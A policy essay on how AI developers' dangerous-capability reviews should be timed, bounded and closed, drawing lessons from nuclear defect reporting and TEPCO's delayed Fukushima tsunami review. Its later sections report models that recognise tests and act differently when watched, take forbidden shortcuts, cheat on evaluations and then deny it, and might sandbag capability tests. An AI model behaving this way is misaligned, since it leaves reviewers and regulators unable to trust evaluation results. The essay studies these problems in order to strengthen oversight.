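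The most serious weakness of requiring notice only when a developer misses its own deadline is that developers can set long deadlines. A company that allowed itself a year for every review would almost never have to notify the regulator. The rule therefore needs a standard period that applies whatever the framework promises, such as 60 days from the first wide internal use.

Requiring developers to tell a regulator when a safety review has passed 60 days would move SB 53 some way from its original design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the California, New York and Illinois laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, since a test can be useless within a year. A reporting duty doesn't go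 out of date in the same way. It leaves the developer free to choose its tests and to take longer over them, as long as it reports the delay.

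## How reviewing a capability differs from reviewing a physical defect

The older rules on deadlines and notice mostly concern things that break. A valve sticks or an ignition switch slips, and the company has to work out how bad the fault is and tell somebody. AI reviews look different in five ways, and each could make the older rules a poor guide:

1. A defect is a departure from a specification, but a dangerous capability may be the product working well.
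2. Defect reviews start from complaints, failures and injuries, but capability reviews should start before any harm.
3. A part stays the same after its review, but a model gains tools, prompts and further training.
4. A company can recall a defective part or cut off access to a model it hosts, but it can't call back a model that other people have downloaded.
5. Injuries eventually show outsiders that a defect review has stalled, but a stalled capability review may leave no evidence.

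All five are partly true, and a pair of invented cases helps to show how far.

### A valve and a model

Suppose a supplier has sold 40 valves to six nuclear plants for their emergency cooling systems. The contract requires each valve to open within 10 seconds, and one plant measures 14 seconds. Engineers have to work out whether the extra four seconds matter. Five of the plants can wait 20 seconds for cooling water, but the sixth needs it within 12, so the slow opening is a defect there and the supplier must report it.

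Now suppose an AI developer has trained a programming model that is unusually good at finding security holes. Customers want this ability so they can repair their own software, but criminals could use it to break into other people's. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) describes a basic test for this ability, in which testers give the model code that contains a vulnerability. On such a test, the developer's new model finds 60 of 100 planted flaws, compared with 35 for its predecessor, but no contract specifies how many would be too many.

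### When the product works well

An inspector can time the valve with a stopwatch, and if it takes longer than the 10 seconds in the contract, the supplier knows there is something to review. The AI developer has only a score that went up. Staff who would report a slow valve as a fault will report the score of 60 as a success, and the marketing department may want to publish it.

A capability threshold can supply the missing figure, but only roughly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that thresholds can be fairly abstract, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has definitively reached one. The developer's threshold might be "substantial help in attacking well-defended networks". Finding planted flaws is evidence of that ability, but a real attacker also has to get into the network and avoid detection.

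Reviewing a safeguard is more like reviewing a physical defect than reviewing a capability is, because a developer can specify what the safeguard should do. If a filter is supposed to refuse requests to attack a named company but lets them through, it has a defect in the ordinary sense. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) used chemistry questions to measure ability and safeguards separately in models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%.

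The part of a capability review that tests a model's filters is much like a defect review, and the older rules suit it fairly well. But a developer could finish that part without establishing what the model is able to do. This matters most inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. These versions have no filters, so testing the filters gives the developer no information about them.

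### Starting before anyone is hurt

Car-safety reviews often start from complaints, as General Motors' inquiry into its ignition switch did. But at least one physical industry reviews dangers before they cause harm. Nuclear suppliers have 60 days to review a departure from the contract, starting when somebody documents it, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to look for anything that could create a substantial safety hazard "were it to remain uncorrected".

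Capability reviews have to start earlier still, because safeguards take time to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual answer, a safety buffer. The developer picks a test result that suggests its models are some distance short of the threshold, measured in effective compute or months, and acts when a model reaches that result.

Delaying the review uses up the buffer. Suppose the buffer is six months and the new model reaches the warning score on 1 March. If the review ends on 30 April, the developer has four months to prepare before it expects a model to cross the threshold. If the review is still open in September, a newer version may already have crossed it. The valve, by contrast, will be just as slow in September as it was in March. If AI progress speeds up, a buffer meant to last six months may last only three.

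The tests are also better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The first inference assumes that the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Suppose a developer tests ten models. Seven find few planted flaws, and their reviews close within a week. The other three find many, and need months of more realistic experiments. After the first week, the only reviews still open are of models that showed a warning sign, so "we have reached no conclusion yet" is itself a reason for some concern.

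The same paper contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers must prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If policymakers bear the burden of proof, people keep using the programming model during those months, whereas if the developer bears it, they wait.

Miotti and Wasil's position has precedent, since high-risk industries commonly put the burden of proof on the company. But waiting can also do harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* warns that a test that is too strict can restrict useful models for no good reason and lose its credibility by the time a real risk appears. Programmers who lose a good bug-finding tool for three months over a false alarm will probably be slower to believe the next alarm.

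### What changes after the review

The supplier made its 40 valves to one design, so a finding about the design covers all of them. Parts do change through wear or redesign, and General Motors changed its switch without changing the part number. But a new valve still has to be manufactured, while a developer can give a model new instructions, let it run code and train it further within a week.

Outside customers give developers some reason to sell model versions that stay fixed, because the customers' own products depend on the model behaving predictably. Kwon and Casper argue that this pressure is missing inside the company. Staff can keep training a model on the company's own data, connect it to internal software and let one AI system call on another, without a release to serve as a natural checkpoint. They doubt that "the system" is easy to define in these conditions.

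Suppose 40 teams at the developer use the programming model, and each has given it different tools. The reviewers tested whether it could find flaws in code they gave it. If one team lets it run programs on the company's servers, that team is using a setup the reviewers never tested. The review record would have to name the tools and permissions it covers as well as the model version.

Constant changes to the model also give reviewers a plausible excuse for never finishing, since there is always a newer version to test. The developer can remove that excuse by freezing one combination until the review ends. This would annoy the 40 teams, but the model would then stay fixed during the review, much like the valve.

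### Getting it back

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that reports a nuclear defect must state how many of the parts exist and where they are. It must also describe the corrective action and give the name of whoever is responsible for it and the time it will take. The valve supplier can do all this for its 40 valves at six plants, though replacing the ones that matter may take months.

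If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut off every user within minutes, which no recall can do. So it has less excuse than the valve supplier for leaving the model in use during a review. But even after withdrawal, an attacker still knows about any security holes the model found, and code the model wrote stays in other people's products.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such models tend to be the easiest to enhance through further training, and that the developer can't monitor them or shut them down. The same is true of models whose weights are stolen.

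The review has to end before the model's weights are public, because after that the developer can no longer use the main remedy, withholding them. A later review still has some value. If it finds that the model helps attackers, the developer can warn the people who maintain the software at risk, and they can repair it. But the fix then depends on the possible victims, which is much worse than being able to fix a physical defect by replacing a few valves.

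### What outsiders can see

Crashes and lawsuits eventually exposed General Motors' stalled review, but only after about a decade and many deaths.

Outsiders can test a model on sale more easily than a reactor valve, because they can buy access to it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* tested models this way, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger the models' safeguards. The result was only an estimate of what the models could do without safeguards, because companies usually keep those versions private.

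Outsiders can't test a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper list the ways people learn about a released product, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and attention from rivals, and find that internal use produces none of them. Regulators then need information to oversee the model, but need oversight powers to get that information. Outsiders might learn that a model has strong hacking skills when it attacks someone, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, but that is like discovering a car's defect through a crash.

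Kwon and Casper also point to industries where regulators act before anyone is injured. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before they start testing. The visibility of internal AI use therefore depends partly on what the law requires.

### The Fukushima reviews

Fukushima Daiichi was a nuclear power plant on Japan's north-east coast, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors overheated and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

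TEPCO was in the middle of a safety review covering both earthquakes and tsunamis. The Japanese parliament's investigation, NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), sets out the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Japan revises its earthquake guideline, and the regulator tells operators to check existing plants against it |
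| March 2008 | TEPCO submits an interim report on one of the plant's six reactors |
| June 2009 | TEPCO submits similar interim reports on the other five, and the official deadline for the whole review passes |
| Undated | TEPCO decides internally to move the deadline to January 2016 |
| March 2011 | The earthquake and tsunami |

On the day of the disaster, the review was 21 months late and still had almost five years to go. TEPCO had learned from its interim work that the plant needed many reinforcements but had added none to Units 1 to 3, the reactors that overheated. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew about the delay and gave no specific instructions.

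The interim reports probably made the delay easier to accept, because each submission and approval made the review appear to be making progress. The regulator accepted the first one in 2009 even though it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other important installations. TEPCO's own account lists tsunami safety among the findings still to come.

*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026), a chapter that draws on evidence from later court cases, describes the tsunami estimate. In 2002 a government earthquake body warned that a magnitude-8 earthquake of the kind that produces large tsunamis could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's calculations used an engineering society's method, which assumed that none would happen off Fukushima. By about the end of 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had decided to adopt the government's view, and in spring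 2008 a firm they commissioned calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea.

The engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to research the question, and to keep the existing design height until the society answered. The engineers' group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw this as "buying time". One of Sakai's staff later testified that he had expected the research to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because nobody had technical grounds for rejecting the government's view.

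A year later the group proposed a team from several departments to work on defences. A manager responsible for making equipment earthquake-proof objected that TEPCO could hardly ask busy manufacturers to design for a wave of unknown height, and Sakai had to agree. The height was officially unknown only because TEPCO had sent its own estimate away for study.

In the summer of 2009, outside experts reviewing TEPCO's interim report brought up the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in 869. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the regulator concluded the following month that the right response would depend on further research into Jogan, so it too was waiting for a study.

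### How good the forecast was

TEPCO disputes much of this criticism. It describes the 2008 figures as trial calculations made "as a reference", and it has argued in court that its precautions suited the science of the time. Its doubts had some basis. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that a 2005 hazard map put the largest likely earthquake off Fukushima and the neighbouring prefecture at magnitude 7.7 to 8.0. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence.

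But doubt about a forecast is a reason to study it further and doesn't justify using the lower number in the meantime. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager who thought it unrealistic to prepare for a 15.7-metre wave, admitted to prosecutors that he had no particular scientific grounds for setting aside the engineers' judgement. Okuyama accepts that managers may weigh costs and other expertise against specialists' advice, but argues that they must first understand the finding they are overruling.

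The engineers' forecast assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0, which releases about 30 times as much energy. The flood reached about 14 metres, roughly as forecast, though some of that agreement was luck. Still, TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. Waterproofing the generator rooms wouldn't have required knowing the exact height of the wave.

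Even after the disaster, the details of how the review had stalled emerged slowly. Prosecutors discovered them in 2012 and 2013, and the public learned them from court proceedings between 2017 and 2019.

### Physical against digital, or observed against forecast

The Fukushima tsunami review can now go next to the valve and the programming model:

| | Valve | Programming model | Fukushima tsunami review |
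|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measured departure from the contract | A planned release, wider access or a warning score | A revised government guideline |
| Evidence | Opening times and each plant's cooling needs | Planted flaws and simulated attacks | Past earthquakes and calculated wave heights |
| Decision | Whether slow opening could cause a serious hazard | Whether the help to attackers is acceptable, and who may use the model | Which wave height the plant must withstand |
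| Remedy | Replacement | Safeguards, limited access or unpublished weights | A seawall, waterproofing or shutdown |
| Where delay can hide | Before anyone documents the fault, or in repeated interim reports | In arguments over what a score means, or in new versions to test | In further research on the wave height, or behind partial reports |

Fukushima Daiichi was a physical plant, but its review had more in common with the model's than with the valve's. While the review was stalled, the plant was working as designed, nobody had been hurt, and outsiders couldn't see the delay. The difference between physical and digital products explains how fast a model can change and how easily people can copy it, but not why reviews stall.

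Roughly, a defect review deals with observed harm, while a capability review deals with forecast harm. An injury is hard to dispute, but a company can always object that a forecast isn't firm enough yet, and more research rarely ends that objection.

But the engineers reviewing the valve are also making a forecast. Nobody has been hurt, and they are predicting what would happen in an emergency that may never come. They can finish quickly because the plants' designers worked out years earlier how soon the cooling water must arrive. General Motors, by contrast, had cars already stalling on the road but no agreement that stalling was a safety matter.

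So it is more useful to ask whether somebody decided before the review which result would require action. TEPCO's engineers had a result, but the company hadn't settled which forecast it would design for. An AI developer whose framework refers only to "substantial" help for attackers is in a similar position, while one that has written down a warning score is closer to the valve supplier. Observed harm also matters, because it brings in lawyers, journalists and regulators who can press a company to finish its review.

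### Which defect rules carry over

Some features of the defect rules need almost no change to work for capabilities, including the nuclear interim report and the order that stopped General Motors from waiting until it knew the cause of a defect. The nuclear requirement to report the number and location of defective parts is also worth copying. For a model, the equivalent is a list of the products and teams that use it, the tools each team has connected to it, and any copies outside the company. A developer that can't produce this list probably couldn't withdraw the model completely.

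A review of a physical defect can be triggered when a part departs from a figure in the contract. A model has no such contract, so a capability review needs a different trigger. A warning score set in advance can replace the contract figure, with a fixed event as a backup.

The rule on use during the review should also change. The nuclear 60-day rule lets a part stay in service, which is often sensible when replacing it means shutting down a reactor. An AI developer can usually switch its staff back to the previous model in an afternoon, so a hold on the new one is easier to justify.

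Fukushima suggests one addition to the defect rules. When a manager sends a question away for more study, the more worrying estimate should apply until the study is finished. Under this rule, TEPCO would have had to plan for a 15.7-metre tsunami until the civil engineers' society gave it a reason to plan for less. The rule would apply from the day somebody asked for more research, which is earlier than a presumption that starts when a review is overdue. Managers would therefore gain much less by requesting research to delay a decision.

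Taking precautions before a review is finished can waste money. TEPCO might have spent a great deal on a seawall and then learned that the tsunami estimate was too high. But temporary measures could be cheaper than permanent ones, and TEPCO could have started with waterproofing and built a wall later. Similarly, the developer of the programming model could limit it to vetted users and keep it off outside networks while the testers run their longer experiments.

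The hardest feature of physical defect review to replace is a customer who can test the product. In the valve example, a plant found the fault because it owned the valve and could time it. Nobody outside an AI company has a copy of a model that only its staff use. Kwon and Casper describe a federal bill that would let US regulators request a company's code, data and model weights, but its enforcement provisions apply only to released systems, and officials would already have to know which company to investigate. An outside tester with standing access to internal models could do some of what the plant did, if the developer had to grant that access before giving the model to its own engineers.

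## When a capability review counts as finished

A completion deadline requires a developer to record a decision by a certain day, but it doesn't settle how much the developer must know by then. The valve supplier's review ends when engineers have compared 14 seconds with what each plant needs, but a capability review could continue for as long as anyone can think of another way to draw a dangerous ability out of a model.

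If a model breaks into a realistic test network even once without cheating, it has that ability. If it fails 50 times, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right approach. So a developer can finish reviewing a dangerous model quickly, but has no clear point at which to stop testing a harmless one.

### What a clean result shows

Statistics can quantify part of this. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. If they all fail, testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest success rate they can't rule out is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

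| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate that testers can't reject |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attacker can try more than once, so a 1% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds. The table gives the success rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter most in hacking, where an attacker often loses little by failing and can see at once whether an attempt worked. They matter less for biological weapons, since somebody would have to test each answer in a laboratory.

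The attempts usually aren't independent either. METR tests AI agents on each task six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. If a developer runs 50 tasks six times each and runs of the same task tend to end the same way, it has 300 attempts but only about 50 pieces of evidence. The bound is then nearer 6% than 1%, so a review should report the number of different tasks as well as the number of attempts.

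### Better elicitation

The 3/n rule also applies only to the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave the model. Their failed attempts don't limit the success rate of someone with a better method.

Recent evidence suggests that the gap can be large. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a 2025 paper by Boyi Wei and colleagues, found that an attacker with eight hours of computing time on advanced AI chips could improve a hacking agent without outside help. The agent's performance on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point. With a 40% improvement, the programming model in the valve comparison would find 84 of the 100 planted flaws instead of 60.

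Giving a model more time to work on each question can help even more, as Google's Deep Think scores suggest if the underlying model was unchanged. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and that extra computing power at the time of use has helped most on complex reasoning tasks. A developer could therefore finish a review, leave the model unchanged, and find a year later that people can do much more with it.

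Poor tools can also hide a model's ability. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, teams of scientists used the model on difficult research scenarios and reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed some of these to the product and its tools, not necessarily to the model. A group with months to build better tools might have got better results from the model.

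No review can try every method, so the closing record should list the ones the testers used and how long they spent on them. If someone publishes a much better method a month later, anyone reading the record can see that the review didn't cover it and should reopen. METR says its evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, including a stage in which staff choose and adjust the software around the model using a small set of practice tasks.

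### Models that suspect a test

A test result is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The underlying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

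This awareness can distort a result in either direction. In November two researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it measured whether they would resist malicious instructions. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, but a developer relying on this test alone would have thought its models less safe than they were.

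A small experiment found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment measured the agent's behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

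Developers don't yet publish enough for readers to correct for the effects of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts it examined, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report gives little idea of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

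These findings mostly concern how models choose to behave, but in capability reviews the worry is that a model might hide what it can do. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In the worst case, a model would hold back every time it considered that it might be in a test. If it considered this in 96% of 300 attempts, only 12 would show its real ability, and 12 failures can't rule out a success rate of 22%. Suspecting a test is very different from deliberately failing it, so the highest success rate that can't be ruled out is probably much closer to 1%, but nobody can calculate it from the number of attempts alone.

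Test awareness can also stop a review from reaching a verdict. It was one reason Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card that Ivanov quotes.

Waiting for models that can't recognise tests would mean waiting indefinitely, because OpenAI says each generation recognises them more easily. In AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but AISI said it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. A developer could close a review with similar findings and caveats if it also recorded what it would do about the remaining doubt.

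### How long a result lasts

A finished review also needs an expiry date. The best public measure of how fast capabilities grow is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By October, its data gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The table shows how much the horizon grows between reviews.

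| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 158 days | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 129 days | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 104 days | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold |

Even a review that takes 60 days, the limit for nuclear suppliers, ends after the horizon has grown by another 38%.

The rate may have risen since then. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate used a measure other than time horizons, but if time horizons also grew twice as fast, they would double about every 65 days and grow sevenfold in six months. A three-month interval would then allow 2.7-fold growth, as much as a six-month interval does at the older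 rate.

A time horizon doesn't measure danger. It covers mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and a model that can handle programming jobs 2.7 times as long isn't 2.7 times as useful to someone making a weapon. Individual horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This uncertainty matters less for setting expiry dates, which depend on the growth rate, than for judging whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

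These rates describe each new generation of models. An unchanged model improves only as people find better ways to use it, so its review can stay valid longer. A developer could let a result expire after six months for an unchanged model and after three months for a model family it is still training. The result should also expire as soon as someone connects the model to tools the testers didn't try.

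### Four rules for stopping

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at more than 1% of simulated break-ins. Testers run 100 attempts, each on a different network, and all fail. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Whether the review is finished depends on the developer's stopping rule.

| Stopping rule | After 100 failures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
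| Fixed testing budget of 100 attempts | The review ends | The budget may be too small to answer the question |
| Preset pass mark, here a rate shown to be below 1% | Testing continues for at least 200 more attempts | A developer can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants |
| Outside sign-off | The review ends when the outsider is satisfied | The outsider may depend on the developer or reach no verdict |
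| "Cannot rule it out" counts as crossing the threshold | The review ends and stronger safeguards apply | Harmless models trigger safeguards |

A fixed budget is the easiest to combine with a deadline because everyone knows in advance when testing will stop. But a team can use the whole budget and learn very little, so the developer should base its size on the question the test is meant to answer. A limit of 1% requires about 300 different tasks, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Expensive tests, such as laboratory trials with human volunteers, can't be run that many times, and the developer has to accept that they can't answer the question.

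Few developers have set a precise pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good unwritten practices would do badly.

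In the review of Mythos 5.2, for example, graders estimated that reproducing the scientists' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model hadn't reached the company's second biology threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, each new model can score somewhat better than the last without any of them being judged to have reached the threshold.

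A pass mark also needs a scoring rule that the developer fixes beforehand. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours counting cheating as failure, 71 hours excluding those runs, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes. It considered none of these estimates reliable. A developer with a 40-hour limit could have decided whether the model passed by choosing the scoring rule after seeing the results.

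Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose a model succeeds at the tested task 5% of the time, and it passes the review if it fails 50 attempts in a row. It has about an 8% chance of passing with one batch of 50 attempts. If the team finds a reason to discard each batch that contains a success and start again, the chance that at least one of ten batches contains only failures rises to 55%. The closing record should therefore count every attempt, including those the team considers spoiled.

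The developer still decides what an outside reviewer sees and can publish, even though outside sign-off in principle removes its control over the conclusion. Readers can't check the judgement in METR's report on Anthropic, because the report rested on confidential data and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic said that this evidence could help rivals speed up their own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that organisations like METR get their access at the companies' discretion.

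The same METR report led to an open disagreement about the threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought from reading the report and the policy that the company had already crossed it. They may partly have disagreed because they meant different models, since METR's estimate concerned a newer internal one. Anthropic's conclusion stood because its arrangement with METR didn't give METR the final word. A sign-off rule has to specify who prevails in such a dispute and by when, and what happens if the outside reviewer reaches no verdict, as happened with Apollo.

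A workable rule would probably combine all four. The developer sets a pass mark and a testing budget large enough to check whether the model meets it, and an outsider confirms that the tests were adequate. If the tests haven't ruled out a dangerous capability by the deadline, the model is treated as having it.

### How developers have used "cannot rule it out"

Developers have applied the last rule since 2025, usually voluntarily. Anthropic applied it in May 2025 when it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, and in July OpenAI did much the same for biology with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI applied the same rule in 2026 when it gave precautionary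 ratings for hacking.

The rule lets the developer finish the review by making a decision on time and protecting people while the question remains open. Any further study doesn't delay the decision. The rule also reverses the effect of weak evidence, because poor tests now count against the model.

All of these examples come from biology and hacking, where developers had safeguards ready. OpenAI didn't apply the rule to the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks' protections against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and consisted mostly of open research directions. A company that can't rule out a danger gives up relatively little by assuming the worst if it has safeguards for it. Without them, the same assumption could mean not using the model at all, so the company is much more tempted to find the evidence reassuring. The companies' record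 with this rule is encouraging, but it comes mostly from the easier cases.

### Dangers without an accepted test

Some abilities have no test that most experts trust. Developers usually put these in a research category with no due date, so reviews of them can stay open for years, as in the earlier hypothetical case of voter manipulation.

The alternative is to set a deadline. Within, say, six months of listing a danger, the developer would have to produce a test that an outside expert agrees could detect it. Otherwise, the developer would have to assume that its most capable model has the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

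There are decent arguments for the undated category. A developer facing a six-month deadline might produce a poor test that gives false comfort. It might also stop listing dangers. Developers are already reluctant to look beyond the familiar ones, since most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

In January 2026 METR said it was working to raise the ceiling of its measurements, because its tests had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. By May an early version of Mythos Preview had reached that ceiling, and METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR wanted a better test and had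 skilled people working on it but still fell behind, so six months may be too short for a harder problem such as loss of control.

Even so, a duty with a deadline is better, provided the deadline leads to a decision about the model and doesn't require the research to succeed. A developer that has no test after six months isn't at fault, but it stops getting the benefit of the doubt. The more serious objection is that developers would list fewer dangers, so someone else should write the list. The EU code already requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control and harmful manipulation, so they can't avoid the deadline by leaving those out.

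Tests also become too easy as models improve, so the duty should recur. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 129 days, a new set of tasks four times as long as today's best model can handle would last about eight and a half months. The developer would need to start building the replacement almost as soon as it had finished the new set.

### What false alarms cost

Assuming the worst will often be wrong. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off each of ten unrelated tests, it has a 40% chance of setting off at least one. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, all five cheated. When asked, they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. So somebody should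 read the successful runs before the developer acts on them.

Precaution can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. In the earlier worked example, safeguards and delay cost the developer $100 million, and an untreated danger cost the world $1 billion. If the safeguards work, precaution is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, the policy would break even with nine out of ten alarms being false. For a milder danger that cost the world $200 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%, so a single rule for every danger would be too strict for some.

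Users bear part of the burden. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately over-cautious filters, and thezvi says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that roughly 5% of ordinary queries set them off. Those queries go to the weaker Opus 4.8. This is a small nuisance for most people, but a biologist may run into it all day because the filters catch a very broad range of biology questions. Thezvi defends the trade because he thinks Anthropic would otherwise have released no model of that class to the public. That comparison is reasonable for Fable 5, but a company can justify almost any restriction by comparing it with no release.

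Bengio and colleagues describe a wider "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Putting an expiry date on a precautionary finding eases this dilemma. The developer would have to reassess the finding after three or six months and either renew the safeguards with reasons, narrow them or remove them. Without a date for that reassessment, safeguards prompted by a false alarm could stay in place indefinitely.

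The best-known false alarm is GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full model in case people used it to produce disinformation or spam, and many researchers thought this was absurd. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the model harmless in hindsight but the concern "highly reasonable" at the time. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it and others studied how people used them, and published the full model that November. The precaution delayed public access to the largest version by about nine months.
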